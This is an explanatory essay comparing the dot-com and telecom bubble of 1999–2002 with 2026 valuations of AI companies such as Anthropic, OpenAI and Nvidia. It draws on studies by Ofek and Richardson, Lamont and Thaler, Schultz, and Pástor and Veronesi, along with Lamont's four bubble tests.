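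Internet shares fit this account well in some ways. The public held only about a fifth of the shares in a typical internet company, and about 3% of all the shares changed hands every day, so investors kept a publicly held share for an average of only seven trading days (Schultz 2006, *Downward Sloping Demand Curves, the Supply of Shares*). Many owners may have held their shares for much longer, but such a short average is hard to explain unless many others were buying to resell.

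Ofek and Richardson also collected evidence that pessimists had trouble selling short. In February 2000, short sellers had borrowed and sold 2.8% of the average internet company's shares, compared with 1.8% at other companies. Internet shares were also harder to borrow. A short seller leaves the money from the sale with the lender of the shares and earns interest on it, and the lender pays a lower rate when the shares are scarce. The average rate was 4.3% for internet shares and 5.4% for others. The options market showed signs of the same difficulty. Traders can combine options to copy the payoff of a share, and the copy should cost about the same as the share. Internet shares were overpriced relative to their copies in 36% of cases, compared with 24% for other companies.

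The difficulty of borrowing particular shares can't fully explain why pessimists didn't bet against internet shares. Schultz, citing his work with Robert Battalio, points out that investors could have used options to bet cheaply against these shares as a group. Fear of losing money probably mattered too. Ofek and Richardson's index of internet shares rose from 200 to 830 in the year to November 1999, so someone who sold $100 of those shares short at the start would have needed $415 to buy them back.

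Researchers also disagree about who the optimists were. Ofek and Richardson blame individual investors, because institutions such as pension funds and mutual funds owned 26% of the typical internet company, compared with 40% of other companies. But *Understanding Speculative Bubbles* (Werner, 2026) describes a later study by John Griffin and colleagues, which tracked trades and found that institutions were the largest buyers of internet shares while prices were rising, with hedge funds the most aggressive. Individuals became the main buyers after the peak, so many professionals seem to have joined the boom and then sold to the public.

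### Palm and 3Com

The shares of the handheld-computer maker Palm are a rare case of a price that was provably too high. Palm's owner, the networking company 3Com, sold about 5% of Palm to the public on March 2, 2000, and planned to give the rest to 3Com's shareholders later that year. Each 3Com share would bring its owner about 1.525 Palm shares. A 3Com share therefore had to be worth at least as much as 1.525 Palm shares, plus something for 3Com's own profitable business and more than $10 a share in cash and securities. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, did the arithmetic with the closing prices on Palm's first day:

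| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Price of one Palm share | $95.06 |
| Palm shares due to the owner of one 3Com share | 1.525 |
| Value of those Palm shares | $144.97 |
| Price of one 3Com share | $81.81 |
| Implied value of the rest of 3Com, per share | −$63.16 |

Together, the two prices implied that the rest of 3Com was worth about minus $22 billion. The Wall Street Journal and the New York Times explained the mispricing the next day, but it lasted for more than two months. People who bought Palm shares directly could have received more of them for the same money by buying 3Com, and would also have owned the rest of 3Com for nothing.

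Traders could not simply short Palm and buy 3Com, because at first there were hardly any Palm shares to borrow. Shorting was so hard that on March 17, when Palm traded at $55.25, a set of options that copied a short sale until November implied a price of only $39.12. As more shares became available to borrow, short sales grew from 19% of Palm's publicly traded shares in the first month to 148% in July. (The total can exceed 100% because someone who buys a borrowed share can lend it out again.) The gap between the two companies' prices closed over the same months.

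Lamont and Thaler looked for every similar case between 1996 and 2000 and found 18 companies that sold a small part of a subsidiary and promised the rest to their shareholders. In six cases, all involving technology companies, the market clearly valued the parent's remaining stake in the subsidiary at more than the whole parent. Each of these subsidiaries' shares then did worse than the parent's. The falls were predictable, at least relative to the parent's shares, which is what Fama said nobody had shown. Few investors could profit from them, though Lamont made some money by trading options on these companies.

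Palm shows that investors can badly misprice a heavily publicized technology share, and that a small sale can distort a valuation. Investors held about $2.5 billion of Palm shares at the first day's price, which valued the whole company at roughly $50 billion. But the case is weak evidence about whether Microsoft or Cisco was overpriced, since their shares were easy to borrow and short.

### The end of the lock-ups

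When a company goes public, its founders, employees and early investors usually agree not to sell their shares during a lock-up period, typically six months. The typical internet company sold only 18% of its shares in its IPO, so a fairly small number of optimists could set the price of the whole company. *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* (Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong, 2005) presents a model of this situation in which the size of a bubble depends on how many shares people can trade.

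Because so many companies had gone public in 1999, many lock-ups ended around the market's peak. By the summer of 2000, holders of almost $300 billion of internet shares had become free to sell, and many did. Ofek and Richardson found that fewer than one insider per company sold shares in a typical month before a lock-up ended, and about four did in the months after. Internet companies' shares lagged the internet index by almost 9% in the roughly four weeks around the end of their lock-ups. Before the crash, the gap was about a third when the following six months were included. Ofek and Richardson concluded that the new sellers overwhelmed the optimists and helped to burst the bubble.

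Schultz tested this conclusion on the crash itself. Internet shares fell 58% in the five weeks after March 10, 2000, which erased almost $700 billion. Companies whose insiders still could not sell fell 61%, the same as companies whose lock-ups were just ending, while companies whose lock-ups had ended months earlier fell 54%. If newly freed shares had caused the crash, the first group should have fallen less. Internet shares tended to move about two and a half times as much as the whole market, and the market's fall explained about 42 percentage points of the loss. Schultz estimated that lock-up endings explained at most 13 points.

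Schultz's test is convincing evidence that the end of lock-ups and the insider sales that followed did not set off the collapse of March 2000. The end of a lock-up usually lowered a company's share price by several percent, and insiders' sales must have used up some of the optimists' money. Nobody has found a single piece of news that set off the collapse either. The resale motive may partly explain it. People who buy because prices are rising have a reason to sell as soon as prices stop rising, and this can happen to all of them at about the same time.

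### Borrowing to lay fiber

The telecom boom began after a 1996 law opened America's local phone markets to competition. New companies rushed to build fiber-optic networks. Most of the cost is in digging trenches and laying cable across oceans, and extra fiber is cheap, so builders installed far more than they needed at first. Few had the profits to pay for this, so they sold shares and borrowed heavily through bonds and bank loans. WorldCom eventually owed about $41 billion. Global Crossing, founded in 1997 to lay undersea cables, owed $12.4 billion within five years.

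Lenders relied on forecasts that were badly wrong. Telecom executives, especially at WorldCom, said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, reported in 1998 that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, doubling every year multiplies traffic by 8, while doubling every 100 days multiplies it by almost 2,000. Engineers were also learning to send many colors of light through a single optical fiber, so each cable could carry much more data than its builders had planned.

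High share prices made the loans look safer than they were. Suppose a company has $10 billion of debt and its shares are worth $40 billion. Its debt is a fifth of its total value, and lenders expect that it could sell more shares to repay them. If the shares fall by 90%, debt becomes more than 70% of the total, even though the company's cables and loans haven't changed. Investors will then no longer buy enough new shares to pay off the debt. Mortgage lenders made a similar mistake a few years later when they counted on rising house prices.

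Equipment makers added to the borrowing by lending to their own customers, a practice known as circular financing, which has returned in the AI industry. If Lucent lent a new phone company $100 million and the phone company spent it on Lucent's equipment, Lucent could report $100 million of sales right away, but it would learn only years later whether the customer could pay. By 2000 Lucent had promised its customers about $8 billion in loans and guarantees, and Nortel and Cisco had promised several billion more. In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a customer that offered wireless internet connections to offices. When Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, Lucent lost a large buyer that was also a large borrower.

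Borrowing played a smaller part in the internet boom than in the housing bubble. Amazon owed about $2 billion by the end of 2000, mostly on bonds that holders could convert into shares. Some investors also bought shares with money borrowed from their brokers. These loans peaked at about $280 billion in March 2000, less than 2% of the value of American shares.

### The telecom defaults

By 2001 telecom companies had far too much fiber capacity. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2002 that only about 3% of installed fiber was in use. That figure exaggerates the waste, since companies had laid spare strands on purpose. Even so, they had to cut their prices sharply to attract customers, and their income fell while their interest payments stayed the same. Internet companies that had run out of money stopped buying capacity, and investors no longer wanted new telecom shares or bonds.

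Global Crossing, which investors had once valued at more than $40 billion, went bankrupt in January 2002. A Singaporean company bought 61.5% of what was left for $250 million. WorldCom went bankrupt in July, after admitting it had hidden billions of dollars of costs. Its bankruptcy was the largest in American history until that of Lehman Brothers in 2008. WorldCom's shareholders got nothing, and most of its bondholders got new bonds and shares worth about 36 cents for each dollar they were owed. Edward Altman, a finance professor at New York University, counted defaults on almost $97 billion of risky American corporate bonds in 2002, or nearly 13% of the market. Telecom companies were the largest group. Just after default, the defaulted bonds sold for an average of about 25 cents on the dollar.

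Much of the fiber remained useful, but the people who had paid to build the networks mostly did not benefit. Investors who bought networks cheaply out of bankruptcy could charge low prices and still make money, and later internet companies benefited too.

### The fall of the Nasdaq and the 2001 recession

The Nasdaq Composite fell 78%, from a record close of 5,049 on March 10, 2000, to 1,114 on October 9, 2002. The companies in it lost about $5 trillion in value. The index then had to rise by about 350% to recover, and it did not pass its old record until April 2015. By then, many of the companies in the 2000 index no longer existed.

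The recession was mild compared with the one after the housing bubble. It lasted from March to November 2001, and the economy shrank by less than 1%, against about 4% after the housing bubble. Unemployment rose from 4.3% when the recession began to a peak of 6.3% in June 2003, 19 months after the recession ended. Telecom workers had a much harder time. The head of the Federal Communications Commission told the Senate in July 2002 that the industry had lost nearly 500,000 jobs in two years.

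Shareholders lost not much less than the nearly $7 trillion that homeowners later lost, so the size of the loss alone does not explain why the crash did so much less damage. The Federal Reserve helped limit the damage by cutting its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, which supported house building and car sales. Who bore the losses also mattered. Most shareholders had bought with their own money and could wait rather than sell. Wealthier families owned most of the shares, and they tend to cut their spending less when they lose money. Banks lost money on telecom loans, but insurers, pension funds and mutual funds held many of the telecom bonds, and these investors did not depend on overnight borrowing the way Bear Stearns did in 2008.

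## The view that AI shares repeat the tech bubble

Most people who compare AI with the late 1990s accept that the technology is useful. The internet was useful too, but most investors who bought internet shares in early 2000 lost money. These critics argue that today's share prices assume enormous profits, that other companies may earn those profits, and that businesses are once again selling shares while prices are high.

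### Share values and the size of the economy

The economist Paul Krugman, in *Pop! Goes the Bubble* (2026), bases this view on the total value of US shares divided by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what the economy produces in a year. He doesn't forecast any company's revenue, because he thinks such forecasts are too uncertain and admits he doesn't understand the technology or the markets well enough to make one. At the end of September, the ratio was well above its dot-com peak. Share prices then fell, but figures in Acadian Asset Management's *The smart money is selling equity* imply that US shares were still worth about $77 trillion in mid-November, more than twice annual GDP. The ratio covers every industry, but AI-related companies made up almost half of the S&P 500 before prices fell and caused most of the ratio's recent rise.

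The steady-growth formula gives the ratio as k/(r − g), where k is the fraction of GDP that companies will pay shareholders next year and g is the rate at which those payments then grow. The ratio can reasonably rise if the economy grows faster or if shareholders receive more of its output. Krugman considers both possibilities. AI might speed up growth, but productivity is growing only slightly faster than its 20-year average. AI might also move income from workers to shareholders, and workers' share of national income has already fallen. The Center for Economic and Policy Research, a Washington think tank, argued in *The AI Bubble Monitor* (2026) that share prices are justified only if productivity grows faster than it ever has or an unprecedented further amount of income moves from wages to profits.

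Krugman's main objection is that today's leading AI companies may not be the ones that earn the profits. The k in the formula includes payments from companies that do not exist yet, and today's shares give no claim on those payments. He writes that investors have valued the large cloud companies "as if they're all future Microsofts", but that some may turn out like WorldCom because cheap Chinese models and other rivals could keep prices down. Jeremy Grantham, co-founder of the investment firm GMO, expects the biggest technology companies to face similar pressure. "We have gone from a monopoly world to a brutal competitive world," he said on a podcast in May, according to Fortune (2026).

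The ratio is only a rough guide, partly because American companies earn some of their profits abroad, which GDP leaves out. A private company that goes public also adds its whole value to the total, even if nobody has become more optimistic about it. SpaceX's listing alone added about 3%. Krugman says he is less confident than he was about the housing bubble, which he identified in 2005, because old patterns may not apply to such a new technology, though he thinks they probably will.

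### Grantham's trend and market concentration

Grantham (2026), in *Valuing AI*, calls any market a bubble when its inflation-adjusted price is two standard deviations above its long-run trend. In a bell curve, only about 2% of observations are that high. GMO found more than 300 such cases across many kinds of asset. In large developed stock markets, prices had always fallen back to the old trend, as they did in the US after 1929, 1972 and 2000.

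The exception is the current American market. Grantham thinks a bubble peaked in December 2021 and was deflating, with the S&P 500 down 25% in 2022, until ChatGPT appeared and prices rose sharply again. He expects AI to follow the pattern of railways, electricity, radio and the internet, which all attracted too much investment before a crash and later exceeded many early hopes. He also argues that investors extrapolate from current profits, so they pay the most for each dollar of profit when profits are unusually high. Shares cost 21 times earnings in October 1929, near a peak in profits, but only 7.5 times in December 1974, when profits were depressed.

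Grantham correctly warned of both the tech and housing bubbles, but his test is a poor guide to timing. The S&P 500 ended 2021 at about 4,800 and passed 7,000 in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Someone who sold at the end of 2021 would have missed a gain of more than 45%. The test also works only if the old trend still applies. If profits have risen permanently, prices could stay above that trend.

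The market has also become unusually concentrated. The ten largest companies account for 36% to 40% of the S&P 500's value, compared with about 27% at the dot-com peak, according to The Next Web's *The AI rally looks like the dot-com bubble. The companies do not*. If investors have overvalued AI companies, a correction would hurt almost everyone who owns an index fund, but the concentration does not show that they have. The largest companies earn much more than their dot-com predecessors did. Nvidia's profit was more than $120 billion in its 2026 fiscal year, and technology companies trade at about 30 times expected earnings, compared with 50 times in 2000. Profits support Nvidia's share price better than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, because both developers lose money.

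### Lamont's first test: overvaluation

Owen Lamont, whose study of Palm and 3Com found a provable mispricing in 2000, looks for four signs of a bubble in the US stock market: overvaluation, a belief that prices are too high but will keep rising, heavy net issuance (new shares sold minus shares bought back), and an influx of new investors. All four were present in 1999 and 2000. At the end of 2025, his *We are Not in an AI Bubble* found three of the signs but not heavy net issuance.

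His evidence on overvaluation includes the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio (CAPE), which divides share prices by average inflation-adjusted earnings over the past ten years. The ratio has averaged 17.6 since 1880, but in January 2026 it was about 40, close to its record of about 44 around the dot-com peak. Japan's was above 90 in the late 1980s.

Lamont gave this test only a weak yes, partly because shares still seemed likely to earn more than bonds. He put the expected difference at 1.6 to 2.6 percentage points a year after inflation, compared with zero or less during the tech bubble. Long-term interest rates after inflation then rose by about 1 point in 2026, which would have cut the advantage of shares to between 0.6 and 1.6 points if nothing else had changed. Lamont thinks the case for overvaluation is now stronger, but in an email to Fortune, quoted in *‘70% chance’ we’re already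 in an AI bubble* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he said the market is "not absurdly overvalued". That fits poorly with his definition of a bubble, which requires an "obviously overvalued asset".

### The second test: too high, but still rising

The second test comes closest to the resale motive in the definition of a bubble, because people who buy a share they consider overpriced are probably hoping to sell it to someone else for more. In a Yale survey in October 2024, large majorities of individual investors said both that the market was overvalued and that it would rise further, much as they had in April 2000. A year later, 67% of individual investors surveyed by the broker Charles Schwab called the market overvalued. In November 2025, a record number of fund managers in a Bank of America survey called shares worldwide overvalued.

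These answers differ from those of home buyers in 2004, who expected a decade of large gains and had little reason to think they were overpaying. But the surveys asked about the whole market, and many people keep index funds in their pensions whatever they think of prices. Professional investors have also become more cautious. Bank of America calculates the percentage of fund managers who hold more technology shares than their benchmark, minus the percentage who hold fewer. In November 2026 the difference fell from 37% to 12%, the largest monthly drop since June 2006.

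Some investors find the widespread worry about a bubble reassuring. Cathie Wood, who runs the technology investment firm ARK, said in November 2025 that this worry was very different from the mood during the tech bubble. Lamont replies in *The myth that talking about bubbles prevents bubbles* that people argued about every famous bubble while it was happening. They wrote poems and songs about the South Sea Bubble of 1720, and senators denounced a "speculative orgy" in June 1929. Journalists used the word "bubble" almost 6,000 times in 1999, by a Wall Street Journal columnist's count. In March 2000 the economist Robert Shiller published *Irrational Exuberance*, in which he argued that shares were overpriced.

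This answers Wood convincingly, because it shows that widespread worry can't rule out a bubble. Lamont also treats worry as a sign that a bubble is under way or close. He has less evidence for that, and admits he has not done a rigorous study. A proper test would also count the times when people worried and no crash followed. A warning can also look wrong for years, as Lamont's did. In 1996 he published research suggesting that the market was overvalued, and over the next few years the S&P 500 doubled and the Nasdaq tripled.

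### The third test: companies selling shares

At the end of 2025, Lamont said there was no bubble because American companies were buying back more shares than they issued. They had bought back about $1 trillion of their shares in a year, which he estimated was roughly $500 billion more than they sold. In the 12 months to November 12, 2026, by his count, they issued $2.4 trillion more than they bought back, or 3.1% of the market's value. At the peak of the tech bubble, net issuance was more than 5% of the market's value.

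SpaceX raised $75 billion but accounts for $2.2 trillion of the total, because Lamont counts a newly listed company at its full market value. Without SpaceX, net issuance was $192 billion, or about 0.25% of the market. The Magnificent Seven (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Tesla) sold $276 billion more in shares than they bought back. The remaining companies together must therefore have bought back about $84 billion more than they sold.

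Share sales in 2026 have been more concentrated than those of the 1990s, when hundreds of companies went public each year. Lamont says one company is not enough to make a wave of issuance, but that waves may become concentrated when a few companies dominate the market. But SpaceX and Anthropic raised $168.5 billion in their IPOs, more than all 476 companies that went public in 1999 combined, even after adjusting for inflation. Adding Anthropic to Lamont's count at its first-day value of $1.3 trillion would raise net issuance to about 4.7% of the market.

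The change in 2026 was also less sudden than it first appeared. In a newer count, Lamont found net buybacks of only $69 billion in the year to November 2025, compared with his earlier estimate of about $500 billion. The evidence he had relied on against a bubble was therefore weaker than he thought at the time.

### Why selling shares can be a warning

Lamont treats companies as the "smart money" because their managers know the business well and can choose when to sell shares. Suppose a company has 100 shares and sells 20 new ones at $100 each. It spends the $2,000 on data centers that are worth what they cost. The table shows who gains if the shares were really worth $50 or $150 before the sale.

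| | Fundamental value $50 a share | Fundamental value $150 a share |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the company before the sale | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| Value after raising $2,000 | $7,000 | $17,000 |
| Value of each of the 120 shares | $58.33 | $141.67 |
| Gain or loss on each old share | +$8.33 | −$8.33 |
| Gain or loss on each new share | −$41.67 | +$41.67 |

When a company issues new shares at too high a price, its existing shareholders gain at the expense of the new ones, even if no founder or employee sells any shares. Managers who think their shares are undervalued have a reason to borrow instead, or to wait before issuing more. A boom funded with equity can therefore still be a bubble.

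One counterargument is that AI developers sell shares because they need money to build. Existing holders sold only about 2% of the shares in Anthropic's IPO, so they did little cashing out. Asked whether companies were selling because the market was overpriced or because they had to pay for AI, Lamont said he wasn't sure and that it "could be both".

Anthropic's history supports the reply. The financial historian Edward Chancellor, who wrote the second part of Grantham's paper, reports that Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021, $580 million in 2022, $450 million in 2023 and $750 million in 2024. Investors who bought in those years made very large gains. Anthropic sold shares then because it needed cash, so the sales were not a sign that its price was too high.

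Issuing shares is a stronger warning sign when a company has other ways to pay. Alphabet and Meta have large profits and can borrow easily, yet both have switched from buying back shares to issuing them, and Meta plans to raise nearly $98 billion from new shares to fund AI. Companies that sincerely believe in what they are building can also be too optimistic. In March, GMO (2026) compared investment by large American companies since 1985 with later share returns, and found that heavy investment tended to come before poor returns. There were only a few big investment booms in those forty years, so this is suggestive evidence about the market and weak evidence about any one company.

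### The fourth test: new investors

Lamont's last test is whether unusually many new investors are entering the market. In 2025, foreigners' net purchases equalled about 1% of all US shares, and South Koreans accounted for 9% of the inflow. American households moved more money from bank accounts to brokerage accounts in March 2025 than in February 2021, during the craze for "meme stocks" such as GameStop. Assets at Robinhood, a popular trading app, more than quadrupled between 2022 and 2025.

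These figures date from before SpaceX and Anthropic went public, so they show that new money was entering the market but not who has bought the developers' shares. If professional investors are cutting back while companies sell more shares, other buyers must be taking their place. Individuals did so after the peak in 2000. In November 2026 Lamont said that "basically" all four signs were now present.

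### Do buyers expect profits or resale?

Analysts at banks and brokers raised their long-term forecast of S&P 500 earnings growth to 20.2% a year, above the previous record of 18.6% in 2000, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist who said ‘no bubble’ just sounded the alarm*. At that rate, profits would multiply by 2.5 in five years. Lamont calculated that analysts have predicted 13% growth on average since 1985, while companies have achieved about 7%. After five years, profits will be 23% below the forecast if analysts are again 6 points too optimistic, and 44% below it if growth is only 7%.

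Investors who buy because they believe these forecasts may be badly wrong, but they are paying for future profits, whereas home buyers in 2004 expected prices to keep rising because they had been rising. If everyone bought for profits, AI shares could be far too expensive without being a bubble in the sense used here, though buyers would lose just as much if the profits failed to appear. The surveys suggest that other investors hold shares they already think are too expensive, which is better evidence that some hope to resell at a higher price. Both groups are probably in the market, but nobody knows how large each one is. The forecasts are also of little use for judging developers, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both private in June.

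### Private shares and missing pessimists

Pessimists can't easily bet against a private company, so a funding round, like an internet IPO in the 1990s, can set a price close to the most optimistic investor's estimate. In Harrison and Kreps's model, investors pay extra for the chance to resell to someone more optimistic. That is less likely with private shares, because their owners can rarely sell when such a buyer appears. An expected IPO restores some of the motive to buy for resale, because early investors can plan to sell to the public later. Anthropic's valuation rose by more than half between its private round in May and its IPO in November, so investors who bought in May with that plan have large unrealised gains.

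Pessimists can also bet against the developers' suppliers and other listed AI companies. Michael Burry, an investor who profited from the collapse of the housing bubble, bought put options on leading AI companies in 2025. A put option pays off if a share falls far enough before a set date, so the buyer has to be right about the timing too. Lamont's *Bubble Watch, Part 4* gives the example of someone who decided in February 1999 that internet shares were overpriced. If she had bought ordinary put options lasting until August 2000, they would have expired worthless, even though the crash had already begun.

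Lamont also points out that issuing new shares has the same effect as short selling, because both add to the supply that optimists have to buy. Going public should therefore make a developer's share price more reliable. But SpaceX and Anthropic sold even smaller portions of their shares than the typical internet company did, so a fairly small group of enthusiasts may still set the price. In *A Catalyst for the AI Bubble Break*, Inker and Pease ask whether a growing supply of shares could end the boom even if demand for AI stays strong. Schultz's study of the 2000 crash gives reason to doubt this, because shares in companies whose insiders could not yet sell fell as much as the rest.

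### How Lamont went from "no bubble" to 70%

| Date | What Lamont saw | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Three signs present, but companies buying back shares | "No bubble today" |
| January 2026 | About $1 trillion of buybacks in a year and few IPOs | "Not a bubble yet" |
| June 2026 | Record profit forecasts, extreme price moves, SpaceX about to list | Alarmed, but undecided |
| November 2026 | Net issuance of $2.4 trillion and all four signs present | 70% chance of a bubble |

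The price moves that alarmed Lamont in June were mostly in chip companies. The memory maker Micron rose 88% in May. In April and May, the gaps between companies' monthly returns worldwide were about twice as wide as usual. Since 1995 they had been wider only in December 1999 and February 2000. Lamont thought this could reflect either speculation or a real change in how much AI companies would earn.

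Lamont gave the 70% figure in an email to Nick Lichtenberg, an editor at Fortune, who published it on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. He offered it as his own judgment and gave no calculation. It refers to the US stock market as a whole, and he could be right or wrong about that whether or not Anthropic and OpenAI are overpriced. When he denied a bubble at the end of 2025, he was talking about listed shares and left open the possibility of one in private markets, where OpenAI and Anthropic were then raising money.

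Lamont said he would become more certain if Anthropic's IPO succeeded and hundreds of smaller companies followed, at about five a week. The IPO succeeded, and two weeks later the shares traded about 45% above the offering price. But the market is well short of the full-blown bubble he described at the end of 2025. In that scenario, OpenAI would also go public, the Magnificent Seven would issue $1 trillion of new shares, and the Nasdaq 100 would double in a year. By early December 2026, OpenAI had postponed its IPO to 2027, the seven companies' net issuance was little more than a quarter of that amount, and technology shares had been falling since October.

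## The view that the prices are a reasonable bet on growth

Nobody can forecast an AI developer's profits ten years ahead. This uncertainty can be a reason to pay more for the shares, though critics treat it as a reason to pay less. Lubos Pástor and Pietro Veronesi, finance professors at the University of Chicago, argued that similar uncertainty justified higher prices for the technology shares of 2000. They later showed how such shares could crash even if nobody had overpaid for them. Defenders of today's prices add that AI companies have real customers and that profits have grown faster than share prices.

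### How uncertainty raises a share's value

Under the steady-growth formula, a share with a required return, or discount rate, of 10% and growth of 5% is worth 1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05) = 20 times next year's payout. If growth is equally likely to be 2% or 8%, expected growth is still 5%, but the share is worth 12.5 times the payout in the slow case and 50 times in the fast one. The average is 31.25 times, or 56% more than if everyone were sure of 5%, because fast growth adds 30 payouts' worth of value and slow growth removes only 7.5.

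Ofek and Richardson calculated that internet companies' profits would have to grow implausibly fast to justify their share prices. In *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2004; journal version 2006), Pástor and Veronesi objected that this calculation treats the growth rate as known, while uncertainty about growth raises a share's value. For example, when a share costs 50 times its dividend and investors require a return of 20% a year, growth has to be 18% if it is certain. If investors think growth could be anywhere in a range about 14 percentage points wide, an average of 13.06% is enough.

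Uncertainty about growth also makes a share's price more sensitive to interest rates. If the required return rises from 10% to 11%, a share with certain growth of 5% loses 17% of its value. The share whose growth might be 2% or 8% falls from 31.25 to 22.2 times its payout, a loss of 29%. On this theory, the rise in long-term interest rates in 2026 should have hurt share prices most at the companies whose growth is hardest to predict.

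### Fitting the Nasdaq's peak

Many technology companies paid no dividends in 2000, so Pástor and Veronesi built a fuller model that compares a company's market value with its book value, the net worth in its accounts. In the model, Nasdaq companies can earn unusual profits until competition wipes out their advantage, which takes 20 years on average. On March 10, 2000, the Nasdaq traded at 8.55 times book value. One calculation assumes that investors expected Nasdaq companies to earn 3 percentage points a year more on their book value than other companies, and wanted shares in general to return 3 points more than safe bonds. The model then gives a price of 4.87 times book value if investors had no uncertainty about the 3-point advantage, and the actual 8.55 times if their uncertainty had a standard deviation of 3.38 points.

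Enough uncertainty could justify almost any price, so Pástor and Veronesi looked for an independent check. Investors who are very unsure of a company's future should react strongly to news, which makes its share price volatile. Their estimate of that uncertainty implies Nasdaq volatility of about 47% a year. Actual volatility was 41% in March 2000 and 47% over the whole year, while the model without uncertainty gives only about 25%. The fit is good for some individual companies too. To justify Yahoo's price of 78 times book value, investors had to see a 1-in-152 chance that it would be as profitable over the next 12 years as Microsoft had been over the previous 12.

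The model can also explain the crash. Nasdaq companies' return on book value fell from 9% in 1999 to −3% in 2000. In the model, investors would respond by cutting the expected advantage from 3 percentage points to 0.9, and the price would drop from 6.9 times book value to 3.4. The Nasdaq actually ended 2000 at 3.5 times book value.

These results make it hard to call the prices of March 2000 plainly absurd, but they don't rule out a bubble. The model is sensitive to assumptions that nobody can observe. With uncertainty of 3 points, the Nasdaq is worth 7.41 times book value if investors want shares to return 3 points more than bonds, and 4.21 times if they want 5. A speculative market would also produce volatile prices. In Scheinkman and Xiong's model, unpredictable businesses have larger bubbles, so uncertainty can raise both the fundamental value and the bubble. Anthropic's 63% rise in nine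 days fits both accounts. Pástor and Veronesi claim only that the prices can be explained without irrational investors, and they cite Lamont and Thaler's study, which includes Palm, as a good example of apparent irrationality.

### Growth close to the required return

The steady-growth formula becomes unstable as growth approaches the required return. In each row below, expected growth is 5% and the required return is 10%.

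| Equally likely growth rates | Price in the slow case | Price in the fast case | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for certain | 20 × payout | 20 × payout | 20 × payout |
| 2% or 8% | 12.5 × | 50 × | 31.25 × |
| 1% or 9% | 11.1 × | 100 × | 55.6 × |
| 0.5% or 9.5% | 10.5 × | 200 × | 105.3 × |
| 0% or 10% | 10 × | no limit | no limit |

In the example with a 20% required return, most of the price comes from outcomes that can't happen, because no company can grow by almost 20% a year forever. The example's range of growth rates runs up to 19.99%. The top percentage point of that range has only a 7% chance of occurring but supplies 62% of the share's value. Without it, the price would be about 20 times the dividend instead of 50.

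The fuller model largely avoids this problem by letting a company's advantage fade slowly and end when competition arrives. Pástor and Veronesi note that if the advantage never faded, they would have to limit its size to get a sensible price. Investors in AI developers disagree most about what that limit should be. An investor who allows even a small chance of decades of extraordinary growth can justify nearly any valuation, and no past company is a reliable guide to that chance.

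Investors used the same reasoning in 1999. The fund manager Bill Miller said of Amazon that "being wrong isn't very costly, and being right has a high payoff". He was eventually right, although in April 2004 the shares cost about the same as they had four years earlier. But investors could have said the same about hundreds of internet companies that failed. The argument explains why a long shot can be worth buying, but buyers can't use it to judge whether a particular price is fair.

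### Rising and falling without a mistake

Pástor and Veronesi (2009), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, tried to explain why shares in a new technology so often soar and then crash. At first only a few small companies use the technology, so its failure would barely affect an investor who owns many different shares, and she asks for little extra return. Good news about the technology makes its companies more valuable, but it also makes the whole economy more likely to adopt it. A disappointment would then hurt her other shares too. Because she can no longer protect herself by spreading her money across companies, she requires a higher return, which pushes prices down.

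Good news can end in a lower share price. If investors require a return of 10% and expect dividends to grow 5% a year, a share that pays a $1 dividend next year is worth $20. If good news raises expected growth to 6%, the price rises to $25. If the technology then spreads through the economy and the required return rises to 12%, the price falls to $16.67, although the company's prospects are better than at the start.

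In the model, investors can't see the fall coming because they don't know which technologies will spread. Pástor and Veronesi ran 50,000 simulated histories, and the economy adopted the new technology in only about 2% of them. In those cases, prices relative to book value on average rose and then fell for about five years. Investors still earned a fair return across all the histories. Economists who look back only at successful technologies will therefore find crashes that look predictable but were not. As evidence, Pástor and Veronesi cite the Nasdaq, whose shares became twice as sensitive to the overall market between 1997 and 2002, and railroad shares, which fell more than others around 1857, when railroads were spreading across the United States.

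If the model is right, a crash in AI shares would not mean they had been in a bubble under the definition based on fundamental value and resale, because buyers would have paid a fair price given what they knew. The episode would still be a bubble under Kindleberger's definition, which is a long rise followed by a collapse.

Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, found a serious weakness in the model. When they reran the original code, share prices boomed and crashed only if the economy had to make a permanent decision on a fixed date about whether to adopt the technology. Just before that date, a little good news can change the decision from never adopting to adopting now, and the required return jumps. When companies can adopt whenever they like, each piece of news moves the expected date only slightly, the required return rises gradually,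 and share prices keep climbing. The 2009 paper had reported a bubble pattern in this more realistic version too, but it had shown prices relative to book value, a ratio that falls because book value grows faster than the share price.

The 2009 model also requires prices to fall while profits are still improving, but in the tech crash profits collapsed along with prices. The earlier model doesn't have this problem, because in it disappointing profits cause the crash. For AI companies, Gutierrez and Ready found that prices and profitability rose together up to December 2025. In the autumn of 2026, AI share prices fell while analysts still expected profits across the market to grow, which is closer to the pattern in the 2009 model. Higher interest rates or doubts about the forecasts could also have caused that fall.

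The two models can also support a warning, since a price can be a reasonable bet and still leave buyers with large losses. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (October 2025) used them to predict that AI shares would become cheaper relative to profits as the technology's importance became clearer. In August 2026, economists writing on the blog of the ECB, the euro area's central bank, concluded from research on past technological revolutions that a correction was likely.

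### Demand and the supply of computing

The usual case for today's prices emerged in 2025. *AI isn't in a bubble* (Edwards, 2025) collected the main arguments from banks and brokers: companies wanted AI tools, share prices were less extreme than in 2000, and the largest technology companies were paying for data centers with their own cash.

Demand still looks strong. In *AI Bubble or Not?*, published on Continuations, the venture investor Albert Wenger writes that people and AI agents use as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process and developers charge for) as companies can supply. Internet companies in 2000 had to wait for customers to get fast connections and become willing to pay online. In *AI Bubble*, Landoni and Wang (2025) add that shortages of electricity, equipment and suitable land limit how fast anyone can build data centers, which may prevent a glut like the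 earlier one in fiber-optic cable. Anthropic's rapid revenue growth supports this view, but OpenAI has reportedly fallen behind its revenue targets.

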